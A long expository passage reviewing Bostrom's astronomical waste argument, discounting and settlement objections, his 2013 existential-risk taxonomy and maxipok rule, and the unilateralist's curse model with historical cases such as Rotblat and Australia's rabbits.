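Ord's figure is twice Christiano's supposed upper limit, but the difference has no practical importance. Both figures imply that Bostrom, if anything, overstated the relative loss from delay, which strengthens the case for safety. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, had already used the 1 in 5 billion figure to reject a desperate rush into space. By his later calculations, a delay of 100 million years would lose only about 2 per cent of the galaxies now within reach. The losses become serious after about a billion years, when 20 per cent would be out of reach. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain reachable.

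These estimates also change what counts as waste. Bostrom opens with suns lighting empty rooms, and he counts every century of unused computing power as lost. But a star will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of its mass as light. According to Ord, dropping matter into a black hole can turn 5.7 per cent of the matter's mass into light, although the engineering would be formidable. If a future civilisation could do something like this, the starlight now shining into space would be a trivial loss.

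A civilisation might even choose to wait. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. In 500 billion years, the same energy could in theory support a trillion times as much computation as it does now. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilisations might hibernate until then. They argue that waiting would be rational if it felt like an instant and carried little risk. Other researchers dispute the benefits of waiting, and Ord warns that no hardware may be able to work at such low temperatures. Still, if Sandberg and his colleagues are even partly right, many of the lives Bostrom counted as lost are only postponed.

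All this assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. If the acceleration were an illusion, no galaxy would be permanently out of reach and delay would waste less. In the opposite case, a "Big Rip", expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. A civilisation would then have a deadline and more reason to hurry. But for a ten-year delay to be as bad as one percentage point of existential risk, the deadline would have to be only about 1,000 years away.

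### The need for aggregation and a low discount rate

Bostrom did not want the argument to depend on any particular theory of wellbeing. Value might include friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness. But he required that value count equally whenever it occurs, and that it be aggregative, meaning that a person's welfare does not count for less just because many other people are also happy.

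He then relaxed both assumptions, arguing that the loss is enormous as long as one significant component of value keeps adding up as the population grows. Suppose half of what matters is cultural diversity, which stops increasing once the population is large enough, and the other half is happiness, which keeps adding up. The lost happiness alone would still make the loss enormous.

Some theories have no such component. If only the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live matters, adding 10²³ people who are exactly as happy as the average adds no value. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord excludes this view from a similar framework because it doesn't let us value each period separately and add up the results. Person-affecting views are another exception, and Bostrom accepts that speed matters much more to people who hold them.

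Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, argue that some of these theories behave more like total utilitarianism than they seem to. Imagine 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 5. Adding ten people at level 8 raises the average by 0.030, and adding 20 raises it by 0.059, almost twice as much. The average view therefore gives nearly proportional weight to extra lives when a very large population exists whatever we do. This supports adding lives only if the existing population, perhaps including animals or distant aliens, is large compared with the one we might add, and the new lives are better than the existing average.

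The condition about timing is harder to relax. Bostrom says that "some degree" of discounting would not change the conclusion, but he gives no rate. He says this when discussing the size of the loss, before he turns to safety, and it holds less well for the safety argument. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, postponing the whole future by one year reduces its value by about 1 per cent. If the chance of success is at least 50 per cent, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of only one or two years, rather than 10 million.

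Even a very low annual discount rate greatly reduces how much the supercluster's future people count. At 0.0001 per cent a year, 10²³ people living 50 million years from now would count for about as much as 19 people today. The argument therefore works with a constant annual discount only if the rate is close to zero, or if a large part of the value comes fairly soon.

Most moral philosophers reject the idea that wellbeing matters less merely because it comes later. Ord agrees, and adds that in experiments people seem roughly indifferent to when others receive a benefit. Uncertainty about survival is a better reason to give the future less weight, but the argument already includes it in the probability of success.

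In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek defend the minority view that our moral concern for future wellbeing should decline over time. They base this on how humans interact with space and time, and appeal to equality and special duties, among other considerations. If their arguments justified a steady discount of even 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's case for safety over speed would lose most of its force.

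### If settlement is impossible or others get there first

Humanity may never settle other star systems. Ord notes that a ship crossing between groups of galaxies would have to survive for millions of years, slow down at the other end and still be able to build an outpost. The journey would be especially difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. Slower ships could also reach less matter, and at a tenth of the speed of light they could get to only a thousandth of what is theoretically reachable.

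These problems reduce the value of the future without making speed more important than safety. If settlement has only a 1 per cent chance of being possible, the expected losses from delaying it and from never attempting it both fall to a hundredth. Even if it is impossible, Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. Ten billion people at a time, each living for a century, would make 10¹⁷ lives over that period, 200 times as many as Sagan estimated. That is a much smaller future than one with space settlement, but cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still save an expected 10 million years of it, far more than a short delay would lose.

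Other civilisations could be a bigger problem for the argument, because if they have already taken everything within reach, the resources aren't going to waste. Bostrom chose the Virgo Supercluster partly for this reason, since we can be less confident about a larger region that nobody else will have settled much of it by the time we arrive. In *Astronomical Waste*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) accepts that a very high probability of an occupied universe would defeat the argument, but finds no plausible case for one.

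Human extinction would also be a smaller loss if another civilisation arrived later. If aliens reached our part of the universe 100 million years after we would have, and made equally good use of it, then from an impartial point of view our extinction would lose only those 100 million years and whatever we would have achieved on Earth beforehand. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about a million years, which is a tenth of Bostrom's figure but still far longer than any delay now under discussion. If the aliens produced little of value, or a lot of suffering, the loss from our extinction would be larger.

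Humanity might also decide to leave some places alone. Ord suggests that a civilisation hoping to bring life to a barren universe might turn to exploration and stewardship instead if it found simple life everywhere. It would then deliberately leave many resources unused, and its members might not consider them wasted.

### How the phrase changed its meaning

The 2003 article uses "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost through delay, but many later writers use it to mean the value lost through extinction. The effective altruism wiki entry *Astronomical waste* gives several examples. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman wrote of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid suddenly made humanity extinct, and in 2019 Siebe Rozendal wrote that extinction would be an "astronomical waste".

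In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead sets out what he calls the astronomical waste argument in six steps, none of which mentions delay. They run from the great expected size of humanity's future influence to the importance of reducing existential risk. He repeated this version the following year in *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, where he called it the standard one. The LessWrong wiki entry *Astronomical waste* defines the term as the opportunities humanity is losing by not colonising the universe, which could cover colonising it late or never doing so.

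The change is understandable, because Bostrom used the value lost through delay to show how large the future could be, and then argued that this size was a reason to prevent extinction. Readers who remembered the conclusion applied the article's title to it. "Waste" also sounds like a natural word for a universe that nobody ever uses.

But the two losses have opposite practical implications. Bostrom argues that the cost of delay is tiny compared with the cost of failure, yet someone who hears that astronomical waste is terrible might reasonably conclude that humanity should hurry. The effective altruism wiki entry therefore suggests using "astronomical stakes" for what humanity would lose in a catastrophe and keeping "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay.

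Bostrom himself used the newer phrase as the title of a talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference, *Astronomical stakes* (Bostrom, 2015), which presented the argument as a reason to make existential risk the overriding priority. The confusion continued under the new title, with EA Global's listing for the talk, *Nick Bostrom* (2015), describing its subject as "the opportunity costs of delayed technological development".

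## The 2013 revision and the maxipok rule

Before revising his theory of existential risk, Bostrom worked on a wider class of disasters. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008) collects chapters by specialists on dangers ranging from supervolcanoes to nuclear terrorism. The editors use "global catastrophic risk" loosely to mean any risk that might seriously damage human wellbeing on a global scale. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage does not qualify. A flu pandemic that kills ten million people or costs $10 trillion does, even if some region of the world escapes it. The editors deliberately left the range in between vague, though Baum (2009), reviewing the book in *Risk Analysis*, took the upper figures as a rough threshold.

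By that standard, global catastrophes have happened many times. The editors' examples include the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the Spanish flu and both world wars. Existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks, limited to disasters from which humanity could never recover. The editors write that how much worse such a disaster would be than other global catastrophes depends on how much weight we give to people who may never exist. Readers who give those people no weight still have good reason to worry about global catastrophic risks.

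The editors also had practical reasons for studying these risks together. Asteroid impacts, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear war would all fill the air with soot and dust, so research on one helps with the others. A precaution against one danger can increase another, which someone who looks at each danger separately may miss.

### The enlarged grid

Five years later, Bostrom (2013) fully revised the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replacing both the grid and the categories of his 2002 paper. The new grid adds harms too small to notice and distinguishes disasters that affect many generations (trans-generational) from those that affect all or almost all future generations (pan-generational). "Crushing" replaces "terminal", with much the same meaning.

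| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Warming of 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational | Loss of one Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |

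The extra rows solve a problem with the 2002 grid, which defined existential risks as both global and terminal. Ageing kills people everywhere, so it seemed to qualify. The 2008 book lists ageing with a question mark. In 2013 Bostrom put it one row below existential risk, presumably because a future cure would spare later generations. He also mentions, but does not explore, two possible extensions of the grid. A "cosmic" disaster would prevent intelligent life from arising anywhere in the part of the universe we could affect, and a "hellish" one would be much worse for its victims than death.

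### Four ways to fail

In 2013, Bostrom replaced his 2002 measure of success, whether humanity became posthuman, with technological maturity, which means having capabilities close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilisation need not, for example, send self-copying probes to settle other star systems or run human minds on computers, but it could quickly do so if it chose. Bostrom then divided existential risks into four classes according to whether humanity reaches maturity and what happens if it does. The last column of the table gives the nearest approximate equivalent among his 2002 categories.

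| Class | Subclass | Example | 2002 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | None | An engineered virus kills everyone | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Unrecovered collapse | Civilisation falls and has lost a resource it needs to rebuild | Crunch |
| Permanent stagnation | Plateauing | A world regime uses surveillance and mind-altering chemicals to stay in power and block progress | Crunch |
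| Permanent stagnation | Recurrent collapse | Civilisation rises and falls many times, then humanity dies out | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Unconsummated realisation | Machines without consciousness replace people | Shriek |
| Flawed realisation | Ephemeral realisation | A good start breaks down into a wasteful race for space | Whimper |
| Subsequent ruination | None | Hostile aliens destroy a flourishing civilisation | Whimper |

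In the 2013 revision, extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is premature, but it no longer has to be sudden, as it did in Bostrom's earlier category of "bangs". He calls it an existential success if humanity fulfils a large part of its potential and dies out when the universe can no longer support life. "Humanity" here means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so it would not be extinct if our descendants changed so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*.

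Recurrent collapse is the least stable form of stagnation. In each cycle, humanity could reach technological maturity or collapse permanently, so the pattern becomes less likely the longer it has to last.

Bostrom split his old category of whimpers in two. A flawed realisation results from a faulty setup, as when humanity reaches maturity without the means to coordinate and competition then wears away what we value. Subsequent ruination covers civilisations that started well but met disaster later. He thinks the only thing we can do about this now is reach maturity in good condition. Subsequent ruination may also be unlikely, because a mature civilisation would have colonies beyond the reach of any local disaster, few dangerous technologies left to discover, and far more intelligence to help it foresee trouble.

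The new scheme still requires value judgements. Bostrom says that extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive classes, whereas flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on what is valuable. Yet his general definition refers to humanity's potential for "desirable future development". Suppose people live comfortably at today's level of technology until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. This is stagnation by the descriptive test, but someone who sees little value in space settlement or digital minds may not think humanity has lost much. Bostrom allows that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, although he expects most would be.

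Flawed realisation covers any outcome in which a mature civilisation permanently achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. Even a future with an enormous population of very happy minds could qualify if it lacked some other crucial ingredient.

### The evidence on probability

Bostrom expects most existential risk to come from human activity. Our species has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. If nature had posed a 1 per cent risk of extinction every century, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would have been about two in a billion. Bostrom acknowledges that observation selection effects weaken this argument, since only survivors can make it. But studies of asteroids and volcanoes also suggest that the risk of extinction from these hazards is very low in any given century. Humanity has no comparable record of surviving advanced biotechnology,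 nanotechnology or machine intelligence.

He had much less evidence for the size of the total risk. To support his statement that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century were typical, he cited two figures in a note. One came from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), which reported an informal poll at a conference in Oxford. Participants gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Their median estimate for human extinction was 19 per cent from all causes, 5 per cent each from nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI, 2 per cent from an engineered pandemic and 0.05 per cent from a natural one.

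Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a space blank to mean zero, in which case the medians are too high. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes may also be more worried than other experts.

The other figure comes from the Stern Review, a British government report of 2006 on the economics of climate change. It assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year, which adds up to 9.5 per cent over a century. Stern's team chose this number to calculate a discount rate and had not tried to measure the risk. Its size is largely a result of rounding. In *Intergenerational wealth transfers and social discounting*, guidance for the British Treasury, Lowe (2008) explains that 0.1 was the lowest value possible at one decimal place. With two decimal places, it could have been as low as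 0.01 per cent a year, or about 1 per cent per century.

Both numbers nevertheless spread. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used them to arrive at about 10 per cent and noted that a 2016 report on global catastrophic risks had also cited them. Several documents that give similar figures may therefore rest on the same poll and the same assumption. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) concluded that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk came from a rigorous method suited to the task. There was no shortage of estimates, since Beard and colleagues later counted 67 numerical claims covering 13 kinds of hazard.

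Bostrom accepts that the true figure could be much higher or lower. He and Ćirković had argued in 2008 that studying only the risks with good data would mean ignoring many of the largest ones. Bostrom also says that the best reason to take the total risk seriously may be how much is at stake. High stakes are a reason to care about even a small probability, but they are not evidence that the probability is 10 or 20 per cent.

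### When a reassuring analysis is wrong

Even a careful calculation can make a risk look too small. Bostrom relies here on Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who asked what to believe when a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

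P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The report gives only P(*X* given *A*), which is one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is, the second part of the sum is one in a million. The total is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the published estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

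Serious mistakes are common enough to make this a concern. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives depend on it. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another required metric ones.

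Doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. If a report puts the chance of disaster at 99.9 per cent, a possible flaw in its argument makes disaster seem less likely. For a moderate estimate such as 10 per cent, an error rate of this size makes almost no difference. The correction matters when the published figure is tiny and the stakes are very high, as in the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth.

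The least certain input is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Changing it from one in 1,000 to one in a million, with everything else the same, lowers the total to about two in a billion. A flaw in a safety report does not make the experiment dangerous, and other evidence may still suggest that it is safe. Ord and his colleagues recommend looking for independent arguments, because two of them are less likely to fail together.

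### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom's three estimates of how much life the future could hold differ enormously, and even the smallest is very large. The table converts each estimate to a number of 100-year lives.

| Possible future | Years of life | Lives of 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| People on Earth only | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological people throughout the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10³² |
| Human minds running on computers | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² |

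For the first estimate, he assumes that one billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years. For the second, he assumes that one star in 1,000 has a planet that could support as many people for as long. Each planet then provides 10¹⁸ years of life, so the total requires about 10¹⁶ planets.

The estimate for computer minds reuses Bostrom's 2003 figures of 10⁴² operations a second for each star and 10¹⁷ for each brain. One star could therefore run 10²⁵ minds. If it shone for five billion years, it would provide 5 × 10³⁴ years of life, more than his biological estimate for the whole reachable universe. About 2 × 10¹⁹ stars would give the total of 10⁵⁴ years. Bostrom also expresses this total as 10⁷¹ operations, but at 10¹⁷ operations a second, that number would provide 10⁵⁴ seconds of life, not years. Providing 10⁵⁴ years would take about 3 × 10⁷⁸ operations.

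He then multiplies the number of lives in these futures by very small reductions in risk. Even if humanity never leaves Earth, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ expected lives. Bostrom correctly describes this as at least a hundred times the value of a million lives.

Bostrom's more extreme example contains an arithmetic error. He gives the estimate of 10⁵² lives only a 1 per cent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. He then considers reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected benefit is 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom values it at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the error strengthens his conclusion.

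Bostrom infers that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might have a greater expected value than saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that saving a billion people would almost certainly change existential risk, for better or worse, and that this side effect would matter more than the lives saved. Both claims assume that future lives count fully and that their value adds up without limit. In a note, he concedes that theories with these assumptions have unsolved problems with infinite values and extremely small probabilities.

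### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

In 2013 Bostrom kept maxipok almost as he had stated it in 2002: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. He still offered it only as a rule of thumb for setting priorities. He argued that altruism is scarce, so we should not waste it on projects that feel good but achieve little.

The titles of the drafts show some hesitation about how high a priority existential risk should be. A 2011 version was called *The concept of existential risk*. A later version, linked in the online discussion *existential-risk.org by Nick Bostrom*, called preventing existential risk "the Most Important Task for Humanity", and the published title called it a "Global Priority".

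Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose a society can spend its savings on a safety programme that cuts the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent, or on a huge party. Extinction is the worst case either way, but it is slightly less bad if everyone has enjoyed a party first, so maximin favours the party. Maxipok favours the safety programme, which raises the chance of an OK outcome from 80 to 90 per cent. Bostrom points out that we can never reduce existential risk to zero, so maximin would always imply that we should act as if extinction were imminent.

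Maxipok ignores differences between OK outcomes, and later critics made this central to their case against it. The broad definition of flawed realisation already addresses part of this objection, since a future that achieves only a small fraction of its potential does not count as OK.

Bostrom also gives non-utilitarian reasons for reducing existential risk. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who based our concern for the future on loyalty to a shared human project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts and a more just society. An existential catastrophe would end that project or leave it permanently stunted. It would also frustrate many people's strongest preferences and prevent us from fulfilling any duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. These are good reasons to avoid catastrophe, but none of them implies that a minute reduction in risk matters more than a billion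 lives. Bostrom accepts that moral theories will differ in how much priority they give existential risk.

The rule also does not specify what governments should do. Bostrom had defended pre-emptive force as a last resort in 2002. In 2013 he warned that politicians could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and that clumsy attempts at foresight could easily increase existential risk overall. He suggested that the most cost-effective step for now might be to fund more research on the risks and how to reduce them.

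### Keeping options open

Bostrom's other argument for avoiding catastrophe is based on our ignorance about what is valuable and does not depend on the enormous number of possible future lives. We may be badly mistaken about which futures are best, and we may not yet be able to imagine the best ones. In that case, we should protect humanity's ability to find out and to act on what it learns. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value".

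Bostrom compares uncertainty about values with uncertainty about facts. If you cannot tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you to enter, even if it is empty. Similarly, suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other effect. If you are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but certain that losing it would do no good, you have a reason to prevent the loss.

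The same reasoning counts against settling the future too early. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie offering humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal but was dismally flawed. He would rather humanity first became wiser, better at cooperating and technologically more capable, without corrupting its values.

Extinction is irreversible, whereas survival preserves options. A wiser humanity could even decide, after long deliberation, that it would be better to bring itself to an end. But survival alone is not enough, because under a permanent tyranny the only people able to use these options might be those least likely to use them well. The argument therefore supports avoiding stagnation and flawed realisation as well as extinction. Its strength depends on how confident we are that later generations will choose better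 than we would.

The order in which humanity gains new abilities also matters. If it acquires powerful technology before it can coordinate, a single invention that is easy to make might let almost anyone cause enormous destruction. Bostrom compares this danger to drawing a black ball from an urn, and he returned to it in *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019).

These considerations led Bostrom to question the usual ideal of sustainability, which is to reach a condition that can last. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on its launch pad for a long time and drift through space for even longer, but in between it burns fuel that will soon run out. If the crew hovered to save fuel, the rocket would stay up a while longer and then crash. They do better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom concludes that humanity should seek a sustainable trajectory,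 a course of development likely to end in safety, even if some stages of it cannot last.

Bostrom does not treat the rocket analogy as a reason for speed, which would run contrary to the main argument of *Astronomical Waste*. He says that the shortest route to technological maturity may not be the safest, and that the problem of minimising existential risk, unlike the rocket's fuel problem, has no known solution. The analogy also assumes that humanity cannot safely stay where it is and that a much safer condition lies ahead. His reasons for thinking subsequent ruination unlikely support the second assumption, but it would be false if new dangers kept appearing at every level of technology.

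## The unilateralist's curse: the model and its remedies

Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Each government studies the question separately and asks only whether the world would be better off. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth expects the benefits to exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost 1°C. None of the governments is selfish, yet the one with the most optimistic estimate has decided for everyone. Armstrong (2016) says in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that most cities could probably afford the technique, so the group of possible actors could be much larger.

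The example comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper that *Social Epistemology* published in revised form in January 2016. The curse is a reason to worry about the easily made, destructive inventions discussed in Bostrom's other 2013 paper, even if everyone who can use them means well.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse, a problem in auctions. Imagine that five oil companies bid for a field that is worth £100 million to any of them. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of £10 million. If each company bids what it thinks the field is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate will average about £112 million. With twenty bidders it will average about £119 million. A sensible company therefore considers what the field is likely to be worth if every other bidder's estimate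 is lower than its own, and bids less than its estimate. This practice is called bid shading.

People often fail to lower their bids enough. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from an experiment that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, in which the average bid was 3.78, although bidders who fully allowed for the curse would have bid about 3.00. In a version of the experiment without a curse, the average bid was 2.03 and the correct bid about 2.00. The participants evidently overbid when they had to work out what they could infer from winning, and not because of a general taste for high bids.

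An overconfident bidder loses its own money, whereas the overconfident government in the geoengineering case is trying to serve the common good, and its mistake harms the whole world.

### The model

Let *V*\* be an initiative's true value to the common good, which is negative if the initiative does more harm than good. Each of *N* agents can carry it out alone. None knows *V*\*, so each forms an estimate equal to *V*\* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. *F*(*x*) is the probability that an agent's error is no greater than *x*.

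When the initiative is harmful, an agent holds back as long as the error is too small to make a negative value look positive. The probability of this is *F*(−*V*\*). If the errors are independent, the probability that all *N* agents hold back is *F*(−*V*\*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The probability that at least one of them wrongly acts is therefore

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.

Suppose that *V*\* is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent will then act only if its error is greater than 1. Since *F*(1) is about 0.841, a single agent makes this mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With five agents, the risk that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58 per cent.

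| Agents able to act | Chance that someone wrongly acts (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 29 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 5 | 58 |
| 10 | 82 |
| 20 | 97 |

Each of the twenty governments is still right 84 per cent of the time. The harmful initiative goes ahead because all twenty would have to be right at once to stop it.

When any one agent can act alone, the group rarely misses a good initiative. If *V*\* is +1, all five agents will be too pessimistic to act only about once in 10,000 times. But the group will also undertake many initiatives that it should have left alone.

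The risk is highest for initiatives that are only slightly harmful, because small errors are enough to make them look good. Five agents will carry out an initiative with a value of −3 less than 1 per cent of the time. But the model measures harm in units of the typical error, so a catastrophic initiative could still have a value of −1 if the agents' estimates were very unreliable. The normal distribution also makes very large errors extremely rare, but people judging a new technology may make them more often.

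### What the result depends on

The curse arises only if the agents' errors are at least partly independent. If all twenty governments relied on the same flawed climate model and made exactly the same error, they would all act or all hold back, and the risk would be 16 per cent, as for a single government. Real governments would share some but not all of their evidence. If half the variance in their errors came from a shared source, the risk for twenty governments would be about 65 per cent, well below the 97 per cent for independent errors but still four times the risk with one government.

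The curse also requires that one agent can carry out the initiative alone and that the initiative's value does not depend on which agent does so. A project that needs ten countries to cooperate is much less vulnerable to the misjudgment of the most optimistic one. The pre-emptive force that Bostrom defended in 2002 would often meet both conditions, since the most alarmed of several powerful states could use it without the others' agreement.

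All the agents in the model aim at the common good. Selfish agents might do something harmful because they gain from it, and better estimates of the common good would not stop them. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. They don't assume any particular theory of the common good, which could include how fairly wellbeing is distributed as well as its total.

The group is biased towards action even when each agent's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Optimistic agents would increase the risk, and pessimistic ones would reduce it, but only to a limited extent. If every government underestimated the value of the initiative by an average of 1, the risk with twenty governments would still be 37 per cent. For any distribution of errors without an upper limit, the risk approaches 100 per cent as the number of agents grows.

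The curse is worse when an action is irreversible, but it also applies to reversible actions, which may do a lot of damage before anyone notices the mistake. Undoing them takes resources, and agents who disagree might keep reversing each other's work.

### Juries and vetoes

Having many decision-makers can also help. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a jury grows, provided the jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Five agents who are each right 84 per cent of the time would reach the right verdict by majority vote about 97 per cent of the time. If any one of them can act alone, they avoid a harmful initiative only 42 per cent of the time.

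Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to move closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to move further above it. The curse arises because unilateral action depends on the group's most optimistic member, whereas voting depends on the middle of the group.

Vetoes create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member can block something good. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and Baldr stays in the underworld. Treaties that every signatory must ratify and committees that can't meet unless everyone attends have the same weakness.

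The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution. If a resolution had a value of +1 and each member judged it independently, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one would wrongly block it. Many real vetoes reflect national interests, so the model doesn't fully apply to them. But governments often defend their vetoes by appealing to the common good. In 2011 the United States blocked a resolution condemning Israeli settlements on the grounds that it would hinder peace talks.

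Requiring unanimous consent would prevent a country from cooling the planet on its own, but it would also let any one country veto a project that the world needed. Bostrom and colleagues count both acting alone and vetoing alone as forms of the unilateralist's curse.

### Cases from history

Real cases rarely fit the model exactly. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. According to Bostrom and his colleagues, he first vowed to tell nobody, and other scientists who had made the same discovery may have done so too. When war broke out, the danger of a German bomb changed his mind. He told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

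The details are less simple in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025). Rotblat told his former professor in Warsaw in August 1939, before the war began, and then told James Chadwick, the head of his laboratory in Liverpool. Brown also describes Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project as far more complicated than the account Rotblat published 40 years later. The case still illustrates how one scientist's judgement can undo the restraint of others, though it is an open question whether Rotblat was wrong to speak.

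Forty years after Rotblat's discovery, the American magazine The Progressive tried to publish an explanation of how the hydrogen bomb works. At the time, probably only four governments had the secret, and all had kept it. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy was protecting nuclear policy from public scrutiny and fuelling the Cold War. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts how a federal judge banned the article in March 1979, although its author, Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources. Newspapers then printed letters that revealed the secret. The government dropped its case, and the article appeared that November.

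The judge had restrained one publisher, but others were free to publish, which is the situation in the model. People still disagree about whether publication did harm. Norman Stockwell, the magazine's publisher, calls the case an important battle for free speech.

The harm is much clearer in the case of Australia's rabbits. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Victoria, imported some from England for hunting, thinking that a few could do little harm. Bostrom and colleagues point out that many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. Genetic evidence confirms that Austin's rabbits started the invasion. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) found in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* that 57 of the 62 mainland rabbits they studied belonged to one closely related group, which they traced to his consignment of 24.

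But others had taken the risk before Austin. The first British fleet brought five domestic rabbits to Sydney in 1788, and settlers introduced many more over the next 70 years. Most of these populations died out or stayed where they were. Alves and colleagues argue that Austin's rabbits spread because their wild ancestry suited them to the Australian environment. The case shows that one person's action can be enough to cause a disaster. It is weaker evidence that Austin was unusually optimistic, since many of his neighbours also seem to have thought rabbits were harmless.

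### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for unilateralist situations, in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others do. Under this principle, agents who care about the common good should act alone less often. They should cut back enough to cancel the group's bias if everyone did the same. The principle applies equally to spoiling an initiative.

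Despite its name, the principle of conformity allows people to disagree with the majority and sometimes to act alone. It sets a target, and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe three ways to reach it.

The bias disappears only if everyone follows the rule. If four of five agents still act on their own estimates, the fifth can do little by holding back. In the example with a value of −1, the risk falls from 58 to 50 per cent if one agent never acts.

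#### Sharing evidence and reasoning

The most obvious remedy is for the agents to talk before anyone acts. If they pool what they know, they can judge the initiative by their combined estimate instead of the highest one. The government that favoured geoengineering might learn that the other nineteen had found a serious side effect.

Discussion can be slow and expensive, and the agents may not know who else is able to act. Sometimes they disagree about whether to share the information at all. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. The scientists can't consult widely without revealing much of what they might want to keep secret.

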